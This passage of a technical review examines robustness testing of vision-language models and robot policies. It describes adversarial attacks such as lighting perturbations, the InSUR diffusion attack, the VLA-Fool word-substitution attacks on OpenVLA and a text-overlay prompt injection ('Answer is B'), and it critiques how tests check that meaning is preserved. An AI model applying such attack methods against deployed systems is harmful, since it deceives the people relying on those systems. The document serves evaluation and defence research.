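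The triangles did fool models in the real scenes. One model captioned a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP had higher frame-level failure rates than OpenAI CLIP, which had lost the most accuracy in the digital test. The regions OpenAI CLIP attended to hardly moved. The digital ranking therefore didn't hold in the physical test, though the physical test also used different objects.

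These results don't establish how often the attack works. Zhao and colleagues present classification rates for selected successful examples, and for captions and questions they picked out frames in which the model had gone wrong. Frames from a fixed camera are also nearly identical, so a high share of wrong frames shows that one setup fooled the model consistently, not that many setups would. Plain torchlight on the same objects would have been an easy control.

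Of the changes in this section, physical changes of light give the strongest guarantee that meaning is preserved, because a backpack lit by a torch is still a backpack. That guarantee doesn't cover every question, though. Strong glare can hide an object from people too, and a coloured beam on a white cup can change the right answer to "What colour is the cup?"

### Images made from a description

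An attacker can also work without an original image. InSUR, a system described by Hu and colleagues, gives a diffusion model an instruction such as "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" and steers the generation so that classifiers won't recognise a boat.

Early in the process the picture is mostly noise, so a classifier's response to it is a poor guide to the finished image. InSUR therefore makes a rough preview of the finished image by running the remaining steps from the current noisy picture in one to four large jumps. It computes the attack loss on the preview with a surrogate classifier, adjusts the noisy picture accordingly, takes one ordinary small step and repeats. In one comparison, the average success rate rose from 43.3% without previews to 60.1% with four jumps.

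The description fixes the meaning only through the generator's training, and an attack strong enough to fool a classifier could also push the generator into drawing something that isn't a canoe. Hu and colleagues respond by generating a twin. From the same half-finished picture, they complete one image with the attack and one without it, and limit the distance between the two. An attack counts only if the classifier recognises the twin:

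relative success rate = (pairs with the twin right and the attacked image wrong) / (pairs with the twin right).

In their stricter test, a wrong label counts as a success only if it falls outside the correct label's broader category, so calling a great white shark a tiger shark doesn't count.

If the twin is recognised as a canoe, that is good evidence that the twin shows one, but it is evidence about the attacked image only to the extent that the two are alike. In the printed examples, the attack adds fog around a castle and changes the light on a jellyfish. These changes seem harmless, but more fog would eventually hide the castle. A description also doesn't fix the details it omits, such as the distance that determines the answer to the question about stopping.

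Hu and colleagues tried the method on VLMs with one multiple-choice question, which asked which of four vehicles a picture shows. Images that fooled the surrogate 97.5% of the time fooled LLaVA-1.5 22% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL 35% of the time. These percentages look like fractions of about forty images (35.14% is 13 out of 37), so the test illustrates that the attack can transfer but gives only a rough estimate of how often.

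### Viewpoint and geometry

Moving the camera doesn't change the objects, but it may change the answers. In the crossing clip, shifting the camera half a metre to the side might hide the pedestrian behind a parked van, and starting it ten metres further back would give the car room to stop.

InSUR can also make three-dimensional objects, which allows a test of real changes in viewpoint. It generates an object, renders it from randomly chosen camera positions and adjusts it so that the attack works on average over those positions. On videos of the rotating objects, the classifier's accuracy fell to 2.8%, compared with 21.5% on ordinary objects from the same generator. The reported success rate of 92.2% therefore applies only to the minority of objects that the classifier could recognise without the attack. When Hu and colleagues rendered attacked objects in another program with different lighting,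 materials and cameras, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 20%, so part of the effect had depended on the original renderer.

Flat changes are simpler because they move a picture's pixels without showing a new side of any object. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) shifted, cropped, padded, rescaled and rotated pictures from the multiple-choice benchmark SEED-Bench. They compared the probabilities a model gave each option rather than its free-form answers, so a rewording couldn't count as a changed answer.

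Shifting the picture changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer in 6.2% of cases, and rotating it changed the answer in 12.2%. Shifts lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. Across 27,944 shifted pictures, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right.

The changes also cluster in certain pictures. Each picture had eight shifted versions. If each version had an independent 6.2% chance of changing the answer, about 40% of pictures would have been affected at least once, but only 16.8% were. The model seems to be near a decision boundary on some pictures and far from one on the rest. Across all the variants, roughly two dozen per picture, 37.6% of pictures had at least one changed answer. That percentage would grow with more variants, so a study that uses fifty per picture can't be compared directly with one that uses five.

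Wani and colleagues assume that a fixed rule preserves the meaning for these questions, but it may not do so for all of them. In their shifts, pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge, so an object at the far left can end up at the far right. A crop can remove the object the question is about.

### Stable answers and moving representations

Wani and colleagues also measured how far perturbations moved the list of numbers that represents the input in the language model's last layer. Shifts, crops and changes of scale moved this representation by 4% to 6% of the average distance between unrelated pictures, and rotations moved it by 9%.

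Text written into the picture moved the model's representation by 78%. Each overlay was a box with a message such as "Answer is B", always naming an option the model had not chosen. The overlays changed only 19.2% of answers, so the model often kept its answer even though its representation moved a long way. The message mattered more than the box, since random characters changed 6.4% of answers and empty boxes 4.3%. Wani and colleagues describe the overlay as a prompt injection, an instruction inserted through the input. The overlay does not change the correct answer, but changing a reply because of it is a different kind of error from failing to recognise a rotated cup.

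The 78% describes words that the model freely generated, so it includes ordinary variation in phrasing. Wani and colleagues rest their main conclusions on the model's state just before it begins to answer, which that variation can't affect. With the options in the prompt, similarity to the original state was 0.918 under text overlays and 0.995 under shifts, where 1 means the same direction. Text overlays still moved the state more than shifts did, but the movement was smaller.

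A model that can locate the pedestrian has to represent her differently when she is further to the left, so movement in the representation is not a fault in itself. A better warning sign is the gap in probability between the model's chosen answer and the runner-up, which Wani and colleagues also track. If a perturbation shrinks that gap without closing it, the answer stays the same, but a slightly stronger perturbation might change it.

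The larger versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3 were more accurate but less stable. The share of pictures with at least one changed answer rose from 37.6% (2B) to 47.6% (4B) for Qwen3-VL, and from 47.1% (4B) to 67.1% (12B) for Gemma 3. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was the most stable model, at 19.9%, but it answered only 33% of the questions correctly. Part of its stability may come from making little use of the picture.

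### Rewording the question

The model receives the question as tokens, and a change that a reader would ignore can alter those tokens considerably. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 such changes to text. Most follow a fixed rule, such as doubling a space, swapping "their" and "there", or removing short function words. A language model writes the others, which include paraphrases, changes of register, and translations into a second language and back.

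Doubling a space is among the perturbations least likely to change a question's meaning. A paraphrase is riskier, because the model that writes it may change the meaning by mistake. If the original question is whether a car can stop before it reaches someone, "Is the car able to halt before it reaches her?" keeps the meaning. "Will the car stop in time?" does not, because the answer also depends on whether the driver brakes.

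Tran had another language model judge whether the original and altered texts meant the same thing. It approved every change to formatting and padding, and 74% of the changes to words. The test covered only six source texts, and the judge made at least one doubtful decision, accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France". When one language model writes the paraphrase and another approves it, both may miss the same errors.

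In tests on text-only models, Tran found that even a doubled space or a typo could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Swapping easily confused words changed about fifty of each model's answers but hardly affected its accuracy, the same pattern as with shifted pictures. Tran also cites *Brittlebench* (Romanou and colleagues, 2026), in which a single perturbation reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. A VLM contains a language model, so it probably shares this sensitivity, but these experiments don't show how much an image helps keep the answer stable.

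Indirect reference is the more natural test for robots, because people say "put that one over there". *When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents VLA-Fool, a set of attacks on the robot policy OpenVLA in the LIBERO simulator. Its text attack finds the word that most affects the robot's action, tries substitutes of one chosen type, and keeps the most damaging one. Substitutes must be the same part of speech as the original, which keeps the instruction grammatical but doesn't ensure that it means the same thing.

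| Type of substitute | Example | Failure rate | Does the task stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaguer reference | "the black bowl" becomes "the one" | 74% | only if a single object fits |
| Other attribute | "red" becomes "blue" | 56% | no, unless the colour was superfluous |
| Looser position or quantity | "left-most" becomes "on the left" | 40–43% | only if a single object is on the left |
| Negation or comparison | "smallest" becomes "second smallest" | 51–52% | no |

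(The ranges cover cases where the printed average differs from the average of the four task categories.)

The failure rate is one minus the rate of task success, so an arm that correctly followed an altered instruction to pick up the blue object instead of the red one would presumably count as having failed. Yan and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded more often when the altered instruction was further in meaning from the original. They interpret this as stronger misalignment between vision and language, but a robot that obeyed every instruction perfectly would produce the same correlation.

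They also give no failure rate for unaltered tasks, but their results imply a rough upper limit on it. If no attack ever helps the robot, its normal failure rate in each task category can't exceed the lowest rate under any attack. These minimums average 27.5%, so looser wording could raise the failure rate by as little as about 13 percentage points or as much as the full 40 or so.

### Changing image and text together

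Changing the scene and the instruction together can preserve the meaning of a task even when either change alone would not. Suppose a robot is told to pick up a red bowl. If we only paint the bowl blue, or only change "red" to "blue" in the instruction, the instruction no longer matches the bowl. If we do both, the task is equivalent to the original.

VLA-Fool's joint attack has a different aim. It looks for an altered image and an altered instruction that together disturb how the model matches words to parts of the picture. Let pᵢ be the features of image patch i and wⱼ those of word j, with primes for the altered versions. The attack maximises the average of

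|cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, w′ⱼ)|

over all pairs of patches and words. Any change in the match counts, including the correct change that follows when the instruction refers to something else.

Average failure rates were between 95.6% and 100%, which Yan and colleagues take as evidence that breaking the link between words and picture is enough to cause failure. But an image attack and a text attack could come close to those rates without interacting. A digital patch inserted among the objects in the image caused failure in 75.4% of cases, and an unrestricted search over words did so in 79.2%. If the two acted independently, together they would cause failure in 1 − 0.246 × 0.208 ≈ 95% of cases. A patch on the robot's arm caused failure every time by itself, so adding a second attack could not raise the rate.

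It is also doubtful that the joint attack preserves the task. The results pair each of the four task categories only with the other three, which suggests that the attack combined scenes from one category with instructions from another. If so, the robot may have received instructions it couldn't carry out in the scene. To show that image and text changes reinforce each other, an experiment would have to run the same tasks with neither change, with each alone and with both, at strengths where a single change still lets the robot succeed fairly often.

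## Changes of motion, timing and physical events

Many questions about a video are about time, so changing the course of events is more likely to alter the right answer than changing the lighting or the wording. Changes to events range in severity from re-timing recorded frames to replacing the events themselves.

### Playing the clip at another speed

Suppose a program retimes a clip so that what originally happened at time t appears at time r(t). If r always increases, events keep their order. Durations stay the same only if r(t) = t + c, which delays the whole clip, and their ratios stay the same only if r(t) = kt + c, which plays it at a constant speed. At half speed, the light in the crossing clip still turns red before the pedestrian steps off the kerb, but four seconds before instead of two.

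Time to collision is also a duration. At the end of the clip it is 25 / 14 = 1.8 seconds, and at half speed it appears to be 3.6 seconds. The answer to the question about stopping is even easier to change, because it depends on a threshold. With a one-second reaction time and the same brakes as before, a car travelling at v metres per second needs v + v²/14 metres to stop, so it can stop within 25 metres at any speed up to about 13 metres per second. Playing the clip at 92% of its normal speed makes the car appear to travel at 12.9 metres per second, which changes the right answer from no to yes. *Seeing Fast and Slow* found that even experts misjudge playback speed by far more than 8%, so a reviewer is unlikely to notice the change.

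If the pedestrian were 60 metres away, the car could stop at the original speed and at any slower one. A test can therefore include slowed clips if it keeps only questions whose answers have enough margin that slowing the clip doesn't change them.

### Missing, repeated and late frames

When frames go missing, the player can either close the gap, which makes everything afterwards happen too early, or hold the last frame, which keeps the later timing right but freezes the scene. A freeze is harmless if the other frames still contain the evidence needed to answer the question. But suppose the crossing clip freezes just before the light changes and resumes just after the pedestrian has stepped off the kerb. The next frame shows a red light and the pedestrian on the road, and a viewer can't tell whether the light changed before she stepped off. The item has to be dropped because the clip no longer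 determines the answer, even though the right answer hasn't changed from yes to no.

Freezing the last half-second causes a different kind of error. The final frame shows the car 7 metres further back than it really is, with 32 metres left, so anyone who takes that frame as current will conclude that the car can stop.

Short faults may also fall between the frames that the model reads, and its answer then says nothing about robustness.

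A late image matters more for a robot because its arm keeps moving. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tests temporary and permanent timing faults. A temporary delay in the camera images or the model's outputs lowered the success rate of the policy OpenVLA-OFT from 97.1% to 79.6% and that of Cosmos Policy from 97.5% to 87.5%. When a fixed delay or a changed control rate lasted for the whole task, 15 of the 17 policies succeeded 5% of the time or less. The other two, LingBot-VA and X-VLA, completed 86.7% and 71.7% of the tasks, so the tasks were still possible.

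### Moving cameras and passing obstacles

Shaking the camera changes nearly every pixel but none of the three answers about the crossing clip, provided that the pedestrian and the light stay in view. Slowly zooming in looks more harmless, but it shortens the apparent time to collision. The height of an object's image is proportional to S/Z, where S is the object's height and Z is its distance from the camera. If the camera approaches at speed v, the image grows by a fraction v/Z of its height each second, so a viewer can work out the time to collision, Z/v, from the growth alone. At the end of the clip, the growth rate is 14/25, or 56% per second. A digital zoom of 10% per second raises it to 66%, which reduces the apparent time to collision from 1.8 to 1.5 seconds. Shaking alternately increases and decreases the growth, so its effect mostly cancels.

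An object passing in front of the camera temporarily hides evidence. If a van covers the pedestrian when she is halfway across the road, a viewer can infer that she is still there. If it covers the moment when she steps off the kerb, a viewer can tell whether she did so before or after the light turned red only if the light had already changed while she was visible on the pavement.

How long the obstruction lasts matters to robots as well. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, an object that blocked the view of the target for the whole task reduced the policy UniVLA to 0.4%, compared with 39.2% when the obstruction was temporary. For π0.5, another policy, the figures were 76.7% and 92.9%. (These and the other averages below come from the results the paper prints for each of its four groups of tasks.)

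### Moving objects and changing physical properties

Moving an object changes the answers to questions about location and distance, but not to questions about which objects are present or how many there are. A robot's task also stays the same, as in the soup tin example.

Physical properties are stranger, because a change can alter the right answer without altering a single pixel. Tyres with friction coefficient μ can slow a car by at most μg, where g is the acceleration of gravity, and the stopping distance is then

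v + v² / (2μg)

with the same one-second reaction. The car's mass has cancelled out, so doubling it changes nothing. Better tyres that slow the car by 9 metres per second every second instead of 7 shorten the stopping distance from 28 to 24.9 metres, and the answer becomes yes. Since the clip ends before anyone brakes, it looks identical in all these cases. A question about stopping therefore has to state how well the car can brake.

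### Before the task or during it

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* is the most extensive attempt so far to compare changes made before a robot begins with changes made while it works. It has 22 static shifts, which apply from the start, and 20 runtime interventions. Each runtime intervention begins at a stage of the task, such as the approach, grasp or placement, rather than at a fixed time, so it reaches slow and fast policies at a similar point. None of the changes involves mass, friction or stiffness. The program imitates a failed grasp by holding the gripper open, and a dropped object by placing the object within the arm's reach.

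The experimenters tested 17 policies, five of them versions of OpenVLA, on eight tasks. Without any change, success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Runtime interventions lowered them by an average of 26.5 percentage points and static shifts by 32.1, although the paper's summary features only the runtime figure. The permanent timing fault accounts for about two points of the 5.6-point difference. Neither average is strong evidence about static or runtime changes as such, because the two lists contain different perturbations.

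High scores on the original tasks also predicted robustness poorly. For example, FastWAM succeeded 97.8% of the time on the original tasks and π0.5 93.3%, but under runtime interventions π0.5 had the higher success rate, 73.8% compared with 70.1%.

The validity check was unusually thorough. The reviewers, who were the paper's authors, ran π0.5 twice on each of the 1,648 altered tasks in each of six rounds, producing 19,776 runs and more than 82 hours of video. They checked that the change had happened as planned, that the task still made sense and that a feasible path remained, and they corrected or removed any task that failed these checks.

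However, a robot's failure at a task doesn't show whether the task was possible. In one group of tasks, the robot has to put a food item into a basket, and an intervention adds an object that blocks or occupies the space near the basket. π0.5 and 15 of the other policies never completed these tasks, but LingBot-VA completed them every time. Its success shows that the tasks were possible more conclusively than another round of review would.

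The test set has 335 items, one fewer than eight tasks times 42 kinds of change, so each task has only one setting per kind of change. That is too few to draw a response curve. The size and direction of the change also vary from task to task.

Each group has two tasks, so one task can dominate a result. In another group, where an object blocked the destination, eight policies scored exactly 50%, the score a policy would get by always completing one task and never the other.

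### When the same change comes early or late

The benchmark pairs some static shifts with runtime interventions of the same kind. The most striking results came from LingBot-VA, which predicts how the scene will develop as well as what to do. It succeeded in 56.7% of runs when the receiver (the object on or in which the robot must place something) had moved before the start, but in only 29.2% when the receiver moved during the task. The difference was reversed for camera changes, with success in 6.3% of runs under the static shift and 60.8% under the runtime intervention.

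| Change | LingBot-VA, static | LingBot-VA, runtime | π0.5, static | π0.5, runtime | Cosmos Policy, static | Cosmos Policy, runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved | 60.4% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 50.4% | 64.2% | 21.7% |
| Receiver moved | 56.7% | 29.2% | 64.2% | 77.9% | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| Obstacle in the path | 88.7% | 92.5% | 17.5% | 22.1% | 14.2% | 9.2% |
| View of target blocked | 93.3% | 96.7% | 76.7% | 92.9% | 97.5% | 95.8% |
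| Camera moved | 6.3% | 60.8% | 0% | 16.3% | 38.3% | 75.8% |

The receiver result is weaker than it looks. Most of the gap comes from the basket tasks, where LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 95% to 0%. In the other three groups, its average fell only from 43.9% to 38.9%. The other policies were split, with nine of the 17 doing worse when the receiver moved during the task and eight doing better.

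Two of the pairs show a consistent difference. All 17 policies did worse when the target moved during the approach than when it had moved beforehand. With the camera, 16 of the 17 did better when it moved during the run, and π0 scored about the same either way. A likely reason is that the arm is already heading for the old position when the target moves late, whereas the policy has already received some good images when the camera moves late, and the camera may also move back.

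But the two changes in a pair can differ in strength as well as timing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* calls the pairs "semantically matched", meaning that they involve the same kind of change, not necessarily the same strength. If the static shift turned the camera further than the runtime shift did, strength alone could explain the gap. To isolate timing, the experimenter would have to move the same camera by the same amount in the same direction and vary only when the move happens and how long it lasts.

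### Whether new pictures help

A further experiment tested whether the policies use what they see after an intervention. Just before the event, the program froze the camera images for about an eighth of the task's normal duration. When the target moved, the frozen images showed it in the wrong place, and OpenVLA-OFT's success rate accordingly fell from 5.4% to 0%. When an obstacle was in the path, however, freezing the images roughly doubled the success rates of π0.5 and FastWAM and raised Cosmos Policy's from 9% to 50%. The obstacle was physically there with or without the freeze, so seeing it seems to have disturbed these policies more than it helped them steer around it.

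Pausing the robot after an intervention seemed to help even more, raising average success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies tested. This doesn't show that the robots only need more time. When the target had moved, FastWAM succeeded 92.5% of the time after a pause and 20.7% without one. Yet when the target had moved before the start, giving FastWAM unlimited time to observe the new position, it succeeded in only 37% of runs. A pause can't explain why it did so much better in the paused runs than in these. The intervention may no longer have been in force when the robot resumed, or may have worked differently in the paused runs.

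Training helps with some changes much more than with others. The experimenters trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with five pairs of changes and 800 ordinary ones, then tested it on other tasks. Its score rose from 19.8% to 96.3% with obstacles in the path, but only from 8.1% to 20.8% with camera changes.

### Two or three changes at once

If two changes caused failures independently, the success rate under both would be roughly the product of the success rates under each alone. The table compares that prediction with the measured rate for π0.5.

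| Combination | First alone | Second alone | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded picture, reworded instruction | 91.7% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Resized object, new table texture | 80.8% | 94.2% | 76.1% | 80.8% |
| Reshaped opening, recoloured object | 70.0% | 92.5% | 64.8% | 12.5% |
| Reshaped opening, arm and gripper out of step | 70.0% | 83.8% | 58.7% | 12.1% |
| Dropped object, restated instruction | 66.2% | 94.2% | 62.4% | 17.5% |
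| Blocked receiver, displaced arm | 22.1% | 78.3% | 17.3% | 73.8% |

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* concludes that robustness to single changes doesn't reliably carry over to combinations. Its main evidence is the third and fourth rows and a three-way combination that also includes the reshaped opening. All five policies tested scored between 9% and 13% on each of these.

That uniformity is suspicious. Recolouring an object lowers these policies' scores only a little by itself, so it's hard to see why combining it with a changed opening would ruin five differently built policies to the same degree. A policy would score 12.5% by always completing one task in eight and never completing the other seven. Perhaps the combined changes made those seven tasks impossible, or the combined runs used a harsher version of the reshaped opening. All 1,648 tasks in the six rounds of review had a single change, and no policy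 succeeded often enough on the combinations to show that they remained feasible.

The last row has the opposite problem. With only the receiver blocked, the five policies succeeded about 18% to 23% of the time, but when the program also displaced the arm, they succeeded 60% to 81% of the time. A second disturbance shouldn't make success three or four times as likely, so the first one probably didn't take effect as usual. For instance, the displaced arm may have reached the receiver after the obstruction had gone. Interpreting a combination requires first checking that both changes occurred at their original strength and that the task could still succeed.

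### Varying appearance and physics separately

An altered video often differs from its original in several ways. If a metal ball replaces a rubber one, the colour, weight and bounce all change, and a wrong answer doesn't show which change mattered. A full-factorial design solves this by including every combination of the factors.

*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests video generators, models that continue a video from its first frame or frames, using simulated events. In these events, an object rolls off an edge, hits another object, or passes behind one and reappears. Each of the first two kinds of event has 900 videos, which combine five scenes, five objects, three appearances, four viewpoints and three values of a physical parameter. The third kind has a fixed viewpoint and 225 videos, bringing the total to 2,025.

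For example, the effect of appearance in videos of falling objects can be measured with 300 sets of three videos, where the videos in each set differ only in the object's appearance. Varying one factor at a time around a single base video would require far fewer videos, but it would show only the effect of changing that object's appearance in that scene and from that angle.

The factors preserve meaning to different degrees. Repainting an object or moving the camera doesn't change the physical event. A different object has a different mass and friction, and a different scene may have a higher edge to fall from, so changing either can change the correct continuation. The physical parameter is the moving object's mass in collisions, its elasticity in falls and its friction in the third kind of event. Begiristain and colleagues give it a low, medium and high value, but not to measure the effect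 of intensity. Because the first frame doesn't show, for example, how bouncy a ball is, they treat the three outcomes as alternative correct answers and compare the generated motion with the closest one.

To measure sensitivity, they compared the quality scores of videos that differed in one factor, then divided the average difference by the difference between repeated attempts at the same video. A value above 1 means the change affected quality more than chance did. Repainting had the smallest effect for most models, though for two weak ones the value was at least 1. Changing the viewpoint caused large differences in every model they tested, even though the event was identical. Because the measure compares only quality, two good videos with incompatible outcomes would still count as consistent.

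The best model, MiniMax H3, met all the quality criteria in only 36% of videos. These results are about generating videos and don't apply to VLMs, which only have to answer questions about them. But the same videos would work well for testing a VLM. One could ask it whether the ball hits the box in each version of a collision, and count how often its answer changes when only the viewpoint changes.

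Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, extend the idea to chains of events, such as one falling block that knocks over the next. They made 2,832 variants of 50 simulated scenes, each by deleting, moving or resizing one object, or changing its mass, and rerunning the simulation. Only the change of mass leaves the first frame untouched. Comparing the original simulation with a variant shows which movements the change affects, so the test can check whether a generator alters those movements and preserves the rest. The nine generators tested did poorly on both. Their timing was also weak even without an intervention. The regions in which they showed motion overlapped the correct ones by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, and by only 0.04 when the motion also had to happen at the right moment.

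### Can a video editor make the change?

A test author without a simulator might ask a generative video editor to make the pedestrian set off earlier. *PhyCoVE* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how well seven such editors carry out physical changes. It uses 533 cases, each with an original video, an instruction and a video of the correct result. In the 508 simulated cases, both videos start from the same state and differ only because of the edit. For the other 25, the researchers filmed real objects before and after adding or removing something.

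Their score compares measured quantities, such as an object's final position or the length of its path. For a quantity q it is

CF(q) = ⟨q_gen − q_src, q_tgt − q_src⟩ / ‖q_tgt − q_src‖²,

where src, tgt and gen stand for the original, target and generated videos, and CF for counterfactual fidelity. If a ball rolls 2 metres in the original, 1 metre in the target and 1.8 metres in the generated video, the score is 0.2, because the editor has made a fifth of the required change. Overshooting the target costs points. As a check, a re-encoded copy of the target scored 0.96 and one of the original 0.004.

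The best editor, MiniMax H3, averaged 0.134, or about one seventh of the physical change. When the instruction changed a physical quantity such as mass or flow rate, no editor scored above 0.019. For removals, six of the seven editors scored at least 0.89 on the removed object but close to zero on everything else in the scene. For example, a toy car stayed afloat after its float was removed. When an object was supposed to disappear partway through, it vanished too early in 44 of 63 videos.

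Such errors would spoil a perturbation test in a way that is easy to miss. In the crossing clip, the right answer becomes yes if the pedestrian sets off a full second earlier. If the editor made only a seventh of this change, she would set off a seventh of a second earlier, and the car would have 27 metres but still need 28. The test would then mark a VLM wrong for correctly answering no, because the answer key assumes that the editor made the full change.

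Ordinary measures of image similarity don't detect this. On most of the measures Yue and colleagues tried, the unedited video scored closer to the target than any editor's output, because most of the picture is the same in the unedited video and the target.

Including a simulator in the editing process gives considerably better results. *VideoPhysEdit* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reconstructs the objects in a video, searches for physical parameters that reproduce their motion, applies the edit in a simulator and uses the new trajectories to guide a video generator. On ten *PhyCoVE* cases with simple rigid objects, it scored 0.481, while no ordinary editor exceeded 0.145. It therefore achieved only about half of the change, even on the kind of scene its developers built it for. The system represents every moving object as a sphere or a box, so it can't yet handle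 a pedestrian.

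## Checking that the meaning survived

If a video editor makes only a seventh of a requested change, the test's answer key will contain a wrong answer, and only a check of the finished item will reveal it. That check has to get the correct answer for the altered input from a person, a simulator or a model other than the one under test. Many studies skip this step and only compute how similar the original and altered inputs are.

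### Asking people the same question

The most direct check is to give people the altered input and the original question. For example, *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026) searched for combinations of image changes (such as blur, fog and cutouts) and prompt changes (such as misspellings and synonyms) that made four VLMs locate objects wrongly. Online workers then saw each altered picture with the exact prompt, and either drew boxes around the objects or rejected the task as unclear. They accepted between 60% and 76% of the tasks, depending on the model, and located the objects more accurately than the model did.

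That comparison favours people in two ways, because the search picked items on which the model did badly and the workers then set aside the ones they couldn't do. The 2,976 assessments also cover at most 144 different items, 36 for each model, and about twenty workers judged each item.

Seeing the original first can make an altered image easier to understand. *VLM-UQBench* (2026), which describes a benchmark of how well VLMs signal uncertainty, reports that the benchmark's developers chose perturbation strengths by viewing 150 altered images at a time next to the originals. Someone who has just seen the pedestrian in a clear frame will find her in the foggy one, so this check can pass items that a newcomer couldn't answer. The developers state that they didn't measure a human validity rate.

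People can also be wrong when the answer key is right. Even experts misjudge playback speed, so if they disagree with the key on a question about speed, the question may still be valid.

### Answers from a simulator

A simulator records where every object is, so a program can compute the stopping distance for every variant of the crossing clip without raters. But the program uses the state of the world, whereas the correct answer for a VLM has to follow from the input. If thick fog hides the pedestrian, the simulator still records her at 25 metres, so the test marks "no pedestrian in view" as wrong. Counting her unobstructed pixels would detect a van in front of her but not fog, which fades pixels without covering them.

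The records may not settle the question either. In *Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used route logs and simulator states to check models' statements about the camera's movement, such as a left turn, but could verify only 78% of them.

### Judgements by other models

An entailment model estimates whether one sentence follows from another. To compare two questions, a program can turn them into statements and test whether each follows from the other. "The car will stop in time" implies "the car can stop in time", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two-way check rejects that faulty paraphrase. Because the check uses only text, it would also wrongly reject changing "pick up the tin by the bottle" to "pick up the tin" when the picture shows only one tin and both instructions set the same task.

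A VLM judge can look at the picture, but it may share the faults of the model under test. If both use the same encoder, an attack that hides the pedestrian from one will also hide it from the other. The judge will then wrongly mark the correct answer as having changed to "no", and the test will discard a valid item that the model failed. Paraphrases carry a similar risk. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), a language model wrote the "equivalent" questions, and any misreading it shares with the tested models could go unnoticed. In *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), a study of errors that VLMs miss when grading answers, people reviewed every altered item that the Gemini models produced.

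When few items are invalid, even a fairly accurate judge can discard more valid items than invalid ones. Rahman and colleagues compared their automatic verifier with two annotators on 120 reasoning steps and found 86% agreement. If a judge misclassified 14% of both valid and invalid items, and 20 of 1,000 items were invalid, it would discard about 137 valid items and 17 invalid ones. If the discarded items were mostly the hard ones, the test would become easier.

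### What similarity scores measure

Attacks rely on similarity scores because a program can compute them at every step of a search. One such score, structural similarity (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and averages the results. At the end of the crossing clip, the pedestrian is about 30 pixels tall and perhaps 12 wide in an 896 × 896 frame, so the 11 × 11 pixel windows that touch her make up about 0.1% of the total. If an edit erases her and the score in those windows falls to zero, the average is still about 0.999.

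Halving the brightness of the whole frame gives 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 for brightness and the same for contrast, or 0.64 overall. (This ignores two small constants in the formula.)

Weissl and colleagues limited their search with a simpler distance measure, the root-mean-square change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped once they found a failure at a distance of 0.1 or less. The table assumes that erasing the pedestrian changes her pixels by half the brightness range, and that the frame's root-mean-square brightness is 0.5.

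| Change to the last frame | Pixel distance | SSIM | Is there a pedestrian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian erased | 0.01 | 0.999 | changes to no |
| Whole frame at half brightness | 0.25 | 0.64 | yes |

The change that ruins the item is therefore more likely to pass under both scores than the harmless one. Weissl and colleagues acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee that the scene's content survives. In their experiments, workers rejected 24% to 40% of the tasks even though a multi-scale version of SSIM averaged between 0.87 and 0.96. Unclear prompts account for some of those rejections.

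LPIPS, the feature-based score from the lighting attack, has the same weakness because it also averages over the picture. The usual score for text is the cosine between two sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to the sentences. Sentences that share a topic and nearly all their words tend to have similar embeddings, even if changing one word, such as "before" to "after", reverses the answer.

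### When ignoring a change is the error

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They distinguish sensitivity errors, in which the model's answer changes but the true label doesn't, from invariance errors, in which the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't.

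Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If a test's limit is below ε*(x), every change it allows preserves the label. But if the distance ranks the frame with the pedestrian erased as closer to the original than the dimmed frame, that limit also excludes the dimmed frame, and the test would miss any sensitivity error there. A limit high enough to include the dimmed frame also includes the one with the pedestrian erased. A model that still answers yes after the pedestrian is erased is wrong, but the test counts it as robust.

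A distance measure that always placed inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels would solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the task, because a program could then label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example.

This is harder for VLMs because the label depends on the question. The dimmed frame should be closer to the original than the erased one for "Is there a pedestrian?" but further away for "Is the picture dark?", so no single distance measure can work for both questions.

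Even if a test needs only a safe limit and not a perfect distance, a limit that is safe for one item may not be safe for another, because ε*(x) varies between items. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road behind her by fewer than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so an attack with ε = 8/255 could erase her completely. The same budget would leave her clearly visible at noon.

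Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They altered digits to look like other digits, changing no pixel by more than 0.4 of the brightness range, and asked 40 people to read them. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit. 37% of the alterations made by an algorithm and 88% of those made by hand succeeded.

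One model was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of this size. On the algorithm's examples, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade examples, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the original label remains correct after any such change.

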